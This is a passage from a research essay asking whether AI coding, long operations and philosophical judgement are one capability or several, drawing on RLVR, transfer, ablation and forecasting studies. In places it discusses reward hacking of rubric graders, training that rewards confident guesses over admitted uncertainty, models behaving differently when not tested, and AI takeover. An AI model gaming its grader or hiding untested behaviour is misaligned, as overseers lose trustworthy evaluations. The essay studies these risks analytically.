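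The most plausible explanation is that models do best when they can reach the answer by applying known rules in a few steps. In the example of the two copies, the rules of evidential decision theory give 2/3 directly. There are no known rules for judging how much an objection weakens a theory or how probable a philosophical claim is. The same is true of finding a proof of an open conjecture, although anyone with Lean can check one. If this explanation is right, the 98% score on DTBench shows that its questions have become routine for the best models, and is weak evidence about their judgement on the disputed parts of decision theory.

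Four benchmarks that differ in so many ways can't establish this. A better test would ask models to choose the stronger of two decision theory critiques, using only critiques on which several experts' ratings nearly matched. It would cover the same subject as DTBench, be multiple choice, and have little noise in its answer key. If models that get 98% on DTBench still did badly, the most likely reason would be that they are weak at judging arguments.

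## Whether the abilities share training effects and internal components

To find out whether one ability affects another, researchers have to change a model's training while keeping everything else the same, or switch off some of its neurons. Comparing finished models on two decision theory tests, even well-matched ones, isn't enough, because the models differ in size, data and training all at once.

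### How RLVR works

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to two projects of 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
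3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is that answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The updated model then moves on to more problems.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.43 here, so the final advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58.

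If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one correct answer in only about 8% of groups of eight. With RLVR, the model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve sometimes. The checker also checks only the result, so a correct answer gets the full reward even if the reasoning was poor.

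### What training on mathematics and code does for other tasks

Helen Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025) how far gains on automatically graded tasks would extend to other tasks. She pointed out that models seemed to have learned very general habits from mathematics and code, such as going back after a mistake and splitting a problem into smaller ones.

Experiments have found that training on one subject can improve performance on others, mostly closely related ones. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that gains carried over between mathematics and code, but found little evidence that they extended to less structured subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six domains. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly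 when the model was trained on them directly. The paper attributes this to the large amount of mathematics, code and science models learn in pretraining, which later training on almost any domain helps to bring out. Pretraining also includes a lot of philosophy, so by that reasoning conceptual questions might benefit too.

Training on one subject can also make a model worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often lowered coding scores. Training a base model (one with only general training on text) on code sometimes made its output so rigid that the graders couldn't find its answers to other kinds of question. Part of that loss was therefore in formatting rather than reasoning. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), however, two small Qwen models scored about the same or slightly higher on programming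 and general reasoning after training on mathematics.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model produced about 1.6 million answers over 200 rounds of training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance on everything else.

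The same training can help one model and hurt another. Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating an answer as two stages, in which a model picks a strategy and then carries it out. In the idealised case they analyse, reinforcement learning eliminates strategies with less support from the training problems and keeps the others in their original proportions.

Suppose a model calculates in response to 50% of questions, tries out cases in 30% and challenges the question's premise in 20%. If mathematics training reinforces only the first two strategies, and does so equally, the model will end up calculating 62.5% of the time, trying cases 37.5% of the time and never challenging a premise. It will do better on a new puzzle that calls for trying cases, and worse on a question whose premise is false. The effect depends on how similar the model's internal representation of the new question is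 to its representations of the training problems. If they have nothing in common, the model will use each strategy as often as it did before training.

Training by imitation seems to transfer to other tasks less well than reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning generalised much better to other tasks than models trained to copy written solutions, which often got worse at those tasks. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, copying solutions made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics, but Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better.

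These studies make it hard to claim that training on verifiable tasks improves reasoning in general, or that it never does. None of them used LMCA or a similar test of how well models judge arguments. None used a task as long as a 32-step network attack either, although BoxNet requires some planning.

### Whether RLVR adds ability or concentrates it

How much RLVR could improve conceptual reasoning depends partly on whether it teaches models anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly doesn't. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a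 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

This can happen when training makes a likely success more likely and a rare success rarer. Here is an invented case with two problems:

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
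| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good as the original when each gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They contrasted RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers and can pick up reasoning it didn't have before.

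One reply is that pass@*k* gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and found that RLVR helped at every number of attempts. Yue's team had anticipated the objection and read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems each had solved. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing evidently doesn't explain those results, but the check covered only about thirty problems per model.

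Other replies concern what happens during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that models learned to solve some that they had previously failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, they lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which longer training broadened the range of problems a model could solve. In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, success within 1,024 attempts often fell, especially in mathematics, but it rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, where Qwen had rarely succeeded before.

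The same team compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers to each question from each version. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model hadn't used on that question. Some of these methods may not be new to the model, because a method it originally used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

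Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using unbalanced data. In their main setting, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network further with GRPO. Practice on the rare digits at first widened the range of images it could recognise, but with more practice it forgot the common digits and the range shrank. A network that skipped the first stage had no such loss. They argue that language models behave similarly, and that training on hard problems expands what a model can do, but forgetting hides the gain on familiar subjects.

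They also found that RLVR hardly changes a language model's internal representations. Their trained models behaved much as if each small parameter change had a fixed effect and these effects added up. This fits the view that RLVR mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, though long training on unfamiliar problems can do more than that.

For conceptual reasoning, making existing ability more reliable could be valuable by itself, because no program can pick the one good objection out of 256 attempts the way it can pick the one correct proof. A model that produces a good objection 30% of the time is much more useful than one that does so 2% of the time, even if the second has the wider range. The loss of rare ideas matters more when an expert is willing to read many attempts in search of something new. All these results come from fairly small open models, and the balance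 may be different for the leading companies' models because of the problems they train on and the scale of the training.

### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 report from the team behind LMCA, describes training a model on arguments without RLVR, using the experts' ratings directly. The model, the open-weight Qwen 3.6-27B, rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Training changed only a small add-on (a rank-16 LoRA adapter) and left the original parameters as they were. The target was a bell curve around the expert's rating, so the penalty was smaller for ratings close to the expert's than for distant ones.

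They repeated this with five different train-test splits of the critiques. The trained model did better on the test critiques every time, and on average closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. It often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Performance was measured by LMCA's ranking error, which compares the order of critiques, so the gain can't come just from lowering every rating by the same amount.

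The main runs went through the training data three times. In a follow-up on one of the five divisions, the researchers trained for longer and used fewer critiques (262 instead of 343):

| Ranking error on test critiques | Original model | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training halved the original error. The trained Qwen may have come close to Opus 4.8, which had an error of 0.050 in a separate small evaluation when it reasoned before answering. But the two models' errors were measured on different sets of critiques, and the researchers tried the longer training on only one split of the data.

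Most of the improvement was on very weak critiques, especially those written by models. In one test set, the original Qwen rated 29% of the worst model-written critiques 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the worst human-written ones. The trained version rated none of either kind that high. Claude Opus 4.5 was also too generous in accepting bad counterexamples to definitions, so the training may have corrected a common fault.

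The training might have taught Qwen only to rate critiques in a certain style lower, since style and quality go together in LMCA. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear. After three passes, the trained model did worse than the original model on two of the five divisions, but after twelve passes, on the one division tested, it did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. Rewording also leaves some superficial clues in place, such as a stock objection that could be made to anything. The ratings used in training came mostly from Emery Cooper, so some of the gain may be agreement with her own standards.

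A few hundred ratings without explanations are far too little to teach a model philosophy. If this result holds up, Qwen already had most of what it needed to tell good critiques from bad ones, but its ordinary training had not led it to use this when rating them. A low LMCA score is then weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, since it could also mean that nobody has trained the model to show it.

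That result would fit poorly both with the view that these abilities are one capability and with the view that they are separate. Training on code and mathematics hadn't fully brought out Qwen's ability to judge arguments, so the abilities don't simply rise together. But the extra training took few resources, which would be surprising if judging arguments were an entirely separate skill that developers had to build from scratch. Training a model to produce good arguments may be harder. The paper also doesn't report whether Qwen's coding changed, which would have tested transfer in the other direction.

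### Rewards for answers that no program can check

A trained judge could supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in place of a program that checks answers. Developers already do something similar with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with a weight for each. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how a language model's yes-or-no verdicts on the criteria become one number:

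reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

All weights count as positive in this sum. Suppose a model has to criticise causal decision theory. The rubric gives 3 points for naming the claim under attack, 5 for showing why it is false, 2 for answering the obvious reply and 2 for not appealing to authority. A critique that meets every criterion except showing that the claim is false gets (3 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.58. GRPO can then compare this score with those of the other critiques in its group, as before. An empty page would get 2/12, or 0.17, because it contains no appeal to authority.

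Rubrics seem to help. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. For tasks with no reference answer, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts from pairs of answers with a recorded preference. One model writes a rubric, another uses it to predict which answer is preferred, and a correct prediction earns a reward.

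Writing a good rubric for an open question is the harder problem. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that broad questions produce vague criteria. When they had a model narrow the questions without further guidance, it invented references that nobody could verify, so every answer failed and the model being trained had nothing to learn from. They instead rewrite each question as a specific scenario, using key points from a stronger model, and then write criteria to fit it. This should work less well when experts disagree about the key points, as they do on whether to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

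A model in training can also learn to exploit any weakness in its grader. When Opus 4.5 accepted a counterexample, a typical person agreed only 47% of the time. A model trained with such a grader would receive more than half of its rewards for counterexamples that people reject. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* expects this to be a major problem if its judge is used to train other models. The paper has not yet tested such training.

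### The hypothesis that RLVR harms open-ended thinking

Transfer could also be negative. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a blog essay, suggests that heavy RLVR might make models worse at philosophy, so an earlier version of a model could be better at it than the released one. This hypothesis is untested, and according to the essay, no known evaluation compares versions of a model with different amounts of RLVR on such work.

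The essay proposes three mechanisms. The first is that RLVR narrows the range of a model's ideas, a claim also at issue in the dispute over pass@*k*. The second is that it discourages admitting uncertainty. In a group of eight answers where only a lucky guess is correct, the guess gets an advantage of +0.875, while "I don't know" gets −0.125, the same as a wrong answer. A model might then learn to give definite answers even to questions that are open or confused. The third is that it makes a model's writing formulaic and full of compressed jargon, which can hide gaps in the argument.

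The essay itself raises most of the objections. Models were already losing variety during training on human preferences, before RLVR was common. Some of the lost variety is bad answers, and asking a model for several candidates can recover some of the rest. RLVR also seems to teach skills that philosophy needs, such as checking steps and keeping a long argument coherent. The evidence of narrowing is hard to interpret because the usual measures count differences in wording. *Rebellious Student* (2026) likewise argues that these measures capture surface variation more than differences in reasoning.

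There is some evidence for the second mechanism on factual questions. According to the essay, OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, twice the rate of o1, an earlier reasoning model. But o3 had a lower ranking error than o1 on conceptual arguments in 2025, so a model can get better at judging critiques even as it gets worse at admitting ignorance. The Conceptual Reasoning Index has also risen steadily since late 2024, during heavy investment in RLVR, which is evidence that RLVR hasn't greatly harmed judgement. The rise is much weaker evidence on whether models have become less likely to think of an original argument, because the index doesn't measure that.

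The essay suggests giving the same questions to copies of a model saved before and after each stage of training. Some questions would have false premises, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, when he proved no such thing. Experts would grade the reasoning, and also each model's best attempt out of many. This comparison would test the narrowing directly, but companies mix the stages of training, and even a copy from before RLVR may have learned from reasoning written by an older RLVR model.

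### Switching off parts of a model

Training experiments show whether improving one ability improves another, but not whether the two use the same parts of a model. Researchers can test that by switching off components and looking for a double dissociation, in which disabling one set of neurons harms the first ability but not the second, and disabling another set does the reverse.

Even a crossed pattern isn't conclusive evidence of separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes that Plaut and Shallice produced such patterns in 1993 by damaging a small network that had no separate modules. The evidence is stronger if the pattern appears in many tasks and models.

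In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers compared a model's activity on the two questions to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer. They then took the 0.1% of neurons that were most important for one task, replaced their activity with their activity on the other question in the pair, and measured the effect on every other task.

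| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The verifiable skills grouped here as formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and understanding code) share many of their most important neurons. Reasoning about objects and about people's feelings mostly relies on other neurons. This separation held in both directions and in all six models. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain it. In GPT-2, an old model that can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, only language was separate from everything else.

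More specialised studies also find that related tasks share internal components. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that the same neurons do arithmetic in symbols, in code and in word problems. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found that disabling units that models use to work out other people's beliefs also made the models worse at understanding implied meanings. The models also got worse at tracking who and what a text is about, so this more basic skill may be what the other two abilities have in common.

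*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled three kinds of attention head, the components that move information between words. Disabling all three destroyed performance on logic problems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, disabling any one kind did no more harm than disabling random heads, but disabling all three did. Components that look specific to deduction can therefore contribute to tasks other than deduction.

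How separate two abilities look also depends on the size of the components examined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested small models on six tasks. When they disabled large components, such as attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, performance on a task fell about as much whether the components had been identified for that task or for another one. The difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they identified the components. When they disabled individual neurons, performance fell far more if the neurons had been identified for the task being tested.

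Those neurons varied widely between examples of the same task, however. For a typical task, the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in any one example. The corresponding figure for large components was 78% or 89%. So two tasks can share nearly all their large components but few of their neurons, and a list of "the neurons for addition" may not fit any particular sum very well. Han's team found a real separation at the level of neurons, but it doesn't show that a model has a separate mechanism for each kind of reasoning.

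### A common workspace

Specialised neurons could still depend on a common resource. Gurnee and colleagues looked for one in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word a model can produce, they found the internal pattern that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They call the combinations of these patterns the J-space. It typically holds about 25 patterns at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

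In one experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's processing, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

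Different processes in a model can use the same internal pattern. The same edit, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 produced the intended answer, or 101 at double strength. Number swaps worked least often.

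The team then gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks while removing the ten most active patterns at each point in the text. It could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text and find facts in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell to near zero. It also did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

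Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the J-space to a shared channel that many specialised systems can read from and write to. This is compatible with Han's results, because different neurons could handle arithmetic and social reasoning and still exchange results through the same patterns. However, Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. They also studied their own company's models, using a tool that finds only concepts expressed by single words or word fragments.

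Judging an objection to causal decision theory presumably requires a model to keep track of several claims at once, so it very likely depends on the J-space. But translation and writing sonnets also depend on the J-space, so even if coding and judging arguments both do, that would be weak evidence that they are one ability.

None of these training or ablation studies covers verifiable tasks, strategic execution and conceptual reasoning together. Han's tasks include no long operations or philosophy, and none of Gurnee's fourteen tasks involves judging arguments. Researchers could already run much of the missing experiment, because Qwen 3.6-27B is open and has a version trained to judge critiques. They could test both versions on code and on a simple cyber range, train another copy by RLVR on code alone, and measure how its ranking error on LMCA changes. They could then disable the neurons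 that matter most for each kind of task and measure the damage to the other two. The cyber range would be the hardest part, since the methods that identify important neurons work best when a task has a single short answer.

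## What one capability or several would mean for forecasts

No experiment has yet tested whether the abilities to write code, run long operations and judge arguments improve together with training, so forecasters have to assume an answer. Forecasters who assume one capability can predict each ability from a general index. Those who assume several need a separate trend for each, and have to allow for one stalling while the others improve.

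The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, leans towards several capabilities rather than one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has separate stages for automating coding and automating research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

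### One forecast made both ways

The best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start saturating in about a year.

Claude Opus 5, which had the highest CRI score that August, has an ECI of 161.6. If there is one capability, a year of progress is 14 ECI points, so LMCA should start saturating when the best model's ECI reaches about 176, however long that takes. If there are several, when LMCA starts saturating depends only on how fast LMCA scores have been rising.

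At 14 points a year, both forecasters say August 2027. They disagree if general progress changes speed and LMCA's own trend doesn't:

| ECI growth after August 2026 | LMCA starts saturating, if one capability | LMCA starts saturating, if several |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 14 points a year | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| 29 points a year | February 2027 | August 2027 |

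The slow case uses Epoch's growth rate for models without reasoning training. The fast case uses METR's November 2026 estimate of the recent growth rate for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the index.

Someone who assumes that the three are one capability can also predict strategic execution from a model's ECI score. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts an ECI score into an expected result. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage cyberattacks, Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI 157.7) succeeded 16.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol (ECI 161.1) 27%. A curve of Epoch's type through these two points gives about 85% at an ECI of 176. This is only an illustration, because the uncertainty ranges of the two ECI scores overlap. The curve also predicts 7% or 8% for Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro, which both scored 0%.

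A forecaster who assumes there are several capabilities would extrapolate the cyber results directly, but would have no forecast for an ability that nobody has measured over time, such as thinking of original arguments.

Data from 2025 give some idea of how well the one-capability method would have worked. Across sixteen models with both an ECI score and a published LMCA ranking error, the rank correlation between ECI and accuracy is about 0.77. Because newer models tend to do better on both, the correlation falls to about 0.5 when release date is held fixed. With only sixteen models, the true value of that adjusted correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. One exception to the pattern is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged arguments at least as well as o1 despite an ECI about 8 points lower.

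With a correlation of 0.5, the general index would help predict which models judge arguments well, but it would leave most of the variation among models of the same age unexplained. The correlation wouldn't show how conceptual scores change when general progress speeds up.

### Why two rising lines fit either assumption

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, and the CRI since late 2024. Any two measures that rise in a straight line over time correlate perfectly, whatever causes each to rise.

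The two indices could well have a common cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), apparently because of reasoning models. Reasoning models might have improved judgement too, but companies could also have raised conceptual scores through separate work on writing and argument over the same two years.

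A change in the slope of the trend lines would be more informative. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for time horizons. If conceptual scores also began to climb faster in 2024, a common cause would be much more likely. Researchers could check this now by running LMCA on open-weight models from before and after that year.

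The rate of progress may have changed a second time since. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports that scores for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which outside researchers examined the company's internal data, estimates that the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that this factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

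The speed-up may not extend to conceptual reasoning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement. A forecaster who assumes a single capability would apply the faster rate to everything, while a forecaster who assumes several would apply it only to tasks like those in the index. Outsiders also can't closely examine the basis for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

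The CRI rose steadily through August 2026, when Anthropic's benchmark scores were supposedly rising twice as fast as before. This difference is weak evidence for several capabilities because the CRI covers released models. The blogger Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models, so the comparison would need their LMCA scores.

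A direct test may already be possible. Globaia reports that by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record on Epoch's index to 174, about 12 points above Opus 5. If there is one capability, Fable 5.2 should have covered most of the distance from Opus 5's LMCA score to the start of saturation. If LMCA has instead kept to its own trend, the best models should have covered only about a quarter of that distance. Part of the 12-point gain may come from Epoch recalculating the scale, since GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's chart and 126 in Epoch's earlier table. The test should therefore use scores from a single version of the index.

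Later results could also help distinguish between the two assumptions. If LMCA scores stopped at 75 while the ECI rose for another year, that would be strong evidence for several capabilities. Stopping near the estimated ceiling of 85 would show very little, so LMCA will be much less useful for this purpose once it saturates.

If many models were unusually good for their release date on both indices, that would be evidence for one capability. Small reversals in rank between models are weak evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the CRI and higher on the ECI, but the ECI gap is only 0.9 points and each score is uncertain by about 3 points.

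### Practice, spillover and feedback

In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what AI will do well, because it determines how much a model can practise. On this view, AI should keep improving quickly at code and mathematics, but should improve at conceptual reasoning only as far as practice on verifiable tasks transfers to it.

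The steady rise in LMCA scores counts against a strict version of this forecast, because no program can check whether an objection to a moral theory succeeds. Either the spillover from verifiable tasks is substantial, or developers have found other ways to train judgement. A forecast for conceptual reasoning depends mostly on how much spillover to expect, which Karpathy's rule doesn't specify.

Toner treats that as an open question, along with what else developers can learn to grade automatically. She argues that rapid progress will continue only if at least one of these questions has a favorable answer. A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. For example, someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical. But a program can easily check that every line of a poem starts with the same letter, even though the poem has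 no single correct version.

In 2025, her best guess was that automatic grading would spread to some new subjects but still cover only a small share of what people want AI to do. Models trained this way would gain enough general skill to learn many other subjects from perhaps hundreds or thousands of carefully chosen examples each. The later experiment that trained Qwen on a few hundred rated critiques fits this guess fairly well. If its result is typical, conceptual reasoning won't automatically keep pace with performance on verifiable tasks, but it will need little extra training to catch up.

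Toner also points out that automatic grading can take a model far beyond human ability, as it did in Go, while imitating human writing tends to produce roughly human ability. Models could therefore match human experts in philosophy while being far better than human mathematicians at mathematics.

Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Wei Dai about whether the philosophical and strategic competence of AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science. Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, is worried about such a gap and considers automating philosophy one of the hardest problems in AI safety. He is uncertain how things will turn out, and thinks this uncertainty itself leaves a lot of room for risk.

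Dai argues that people understand good reasoning in mathematics and science much better than in philosophy. Mathematics has axioms and proofs, and science has at least an idealised theory of learning from evidence, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Philosophy has nothing comparable, and its methods also look different from those of science. He thinks it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for both.

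The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that philosophy is exceptional in this way. He thinks it is a science that differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, so theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. If he is right, methods that can automate theoretical physics might also automate philosophy.

Philosophy doesn't automatically get the feedback that other sciences have by being called a science. An engineer who gets the physics of a bridge wrong will probably find out, but a society can hold a mistaken moral theory for centuries without any measurement revealing the mistake. Williamson's view weakens one reason to expect a lag, but doesn't explain how a model would learn that its philosophical conclusions were wrong.

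### Demand for conceptual work

Another reply to Dai is that companies will pay for conceptual reasoning because ordinary science needs it. A biologist has to decide what counts as the same disease in two patients, and an economist has to notice when two studies use "productivity" for different things. An AI scientist that couldn't do this would be much less useful, so its developers would have a strong incentive to improve its conceptual reasoning.

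It's much easier to check a flaw that a model reports than to check that it hasn't missed one. A paper's author can usually see whether a complaint that the paper confuses two ideas is right, but can't easily confirm that nothing important is missing. Developers could hide flaws in papers and reward models for finding them, but this would train models on the kinds of flaw that people already know about.

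Demand may also be much stronger for scientific concepts that lead to better experiments or products than for work on ethics or the foundations of decision theory. This difference matters less if skill at one kind of conceptual work carries over to the others.

Some people who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein think language models are already close to the best humans at an important part of philosophy. Wittgenstein held that philosophy should clear up confusions in language rather than build general theories. People already use language models to criticise and clarify their writing, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep improving this ability.

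It isn't clear that models are very good at clarification. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the models' repeated repairs mostly made definitions longer without making them more accurate. A model may still be very useful to someone who asks for one criticism at a time and decides which to accept.

### Whether strategic ability arrives last

In a discussion under a post by Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, one participant saw some risk that strategic ability would be the last thing missing from an AI powerful enough to take over the world. A reply described a broader view that this concern might be part of, in which strategic thinking is the main obstacle to further progress. On this view, nobody knows when developers will overcome the obstacle, partly because human choices could speed up or delay that work. Soon after they do, the future is largely fixed, because the only company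 with such a system can use it to improve its AI and gain a decisive lead. If this view is right, forecasters can learn little from trends in coding about when developers will overcome the obstacle, which is the date that matters most.

The reply rejected this as too simple and predicted that models would improve at different parts of strategy over a long period, with modest benefits each time. For example, a company with a 10% better strategist might become only about 5% more effective each year. Large software projects may also be difficult mainly because a model has to keep track of so much information, so training on code could help more than better strategy would. Some systems might be "idiot savants" that earn a great deal in coding or finance while reasoning badly about other important matters.

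Progress in cybersecurity since then looks gradual on both AISI's ranges and CyScenarioBench, but the evaluators chose the goal in those tests. The discussion was about a broader ability that includes choosing goals for a whole company, and that ability might improve less smoothly.

### Why the order matters

AI systems might be able to carry out long operations before they can reliably judge whether a plan is sound. Suppose a company asks a model to prepare the safety case for its successor, an argument that the new model is safe to release. The model runs 10,000 tests in a weekend and writes a clear report. The argument depends on the new model behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. A model with poor judgment might list this assumption as one of twenty minor limitations, as a research agent did with the decisive objection to its own paper. The company would then have a lot of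 competent work supporting a bad conclusion.

Faster progress makes such a gap more serious. According to Globaia, two readings fit METR's result. If Anthropic's speed-up was a single jump and the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each improvement speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years of progress. If conceptual reasoning kept its old pace, it would fall behind by about one year of progress in the first case and three or four in the second.

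All six of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as a system that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches the research taste of its best people. The forecast therefore depends on taste improving quickly too, although METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks. If taste improves more slowly than coding, the superhuman researcher should arrive later than automated coding.

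It would be safer if models became good judges before they could carry out long operations without help, because people could then use them to examine plans and safety arguments while the models were still fairly easy to control. Cooper and colleagues similarly think that whether people address AI's risks in time may depend largely on how early AI can do or assist risk-reducing work, relative to when dangerous capabilities arrive. They therefore suggest selectively improving the relevant skills, including reasoning about how to govern and align AI. Selective improvement would make little sense if training could only raise all abilities together.

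### The case for arriving together

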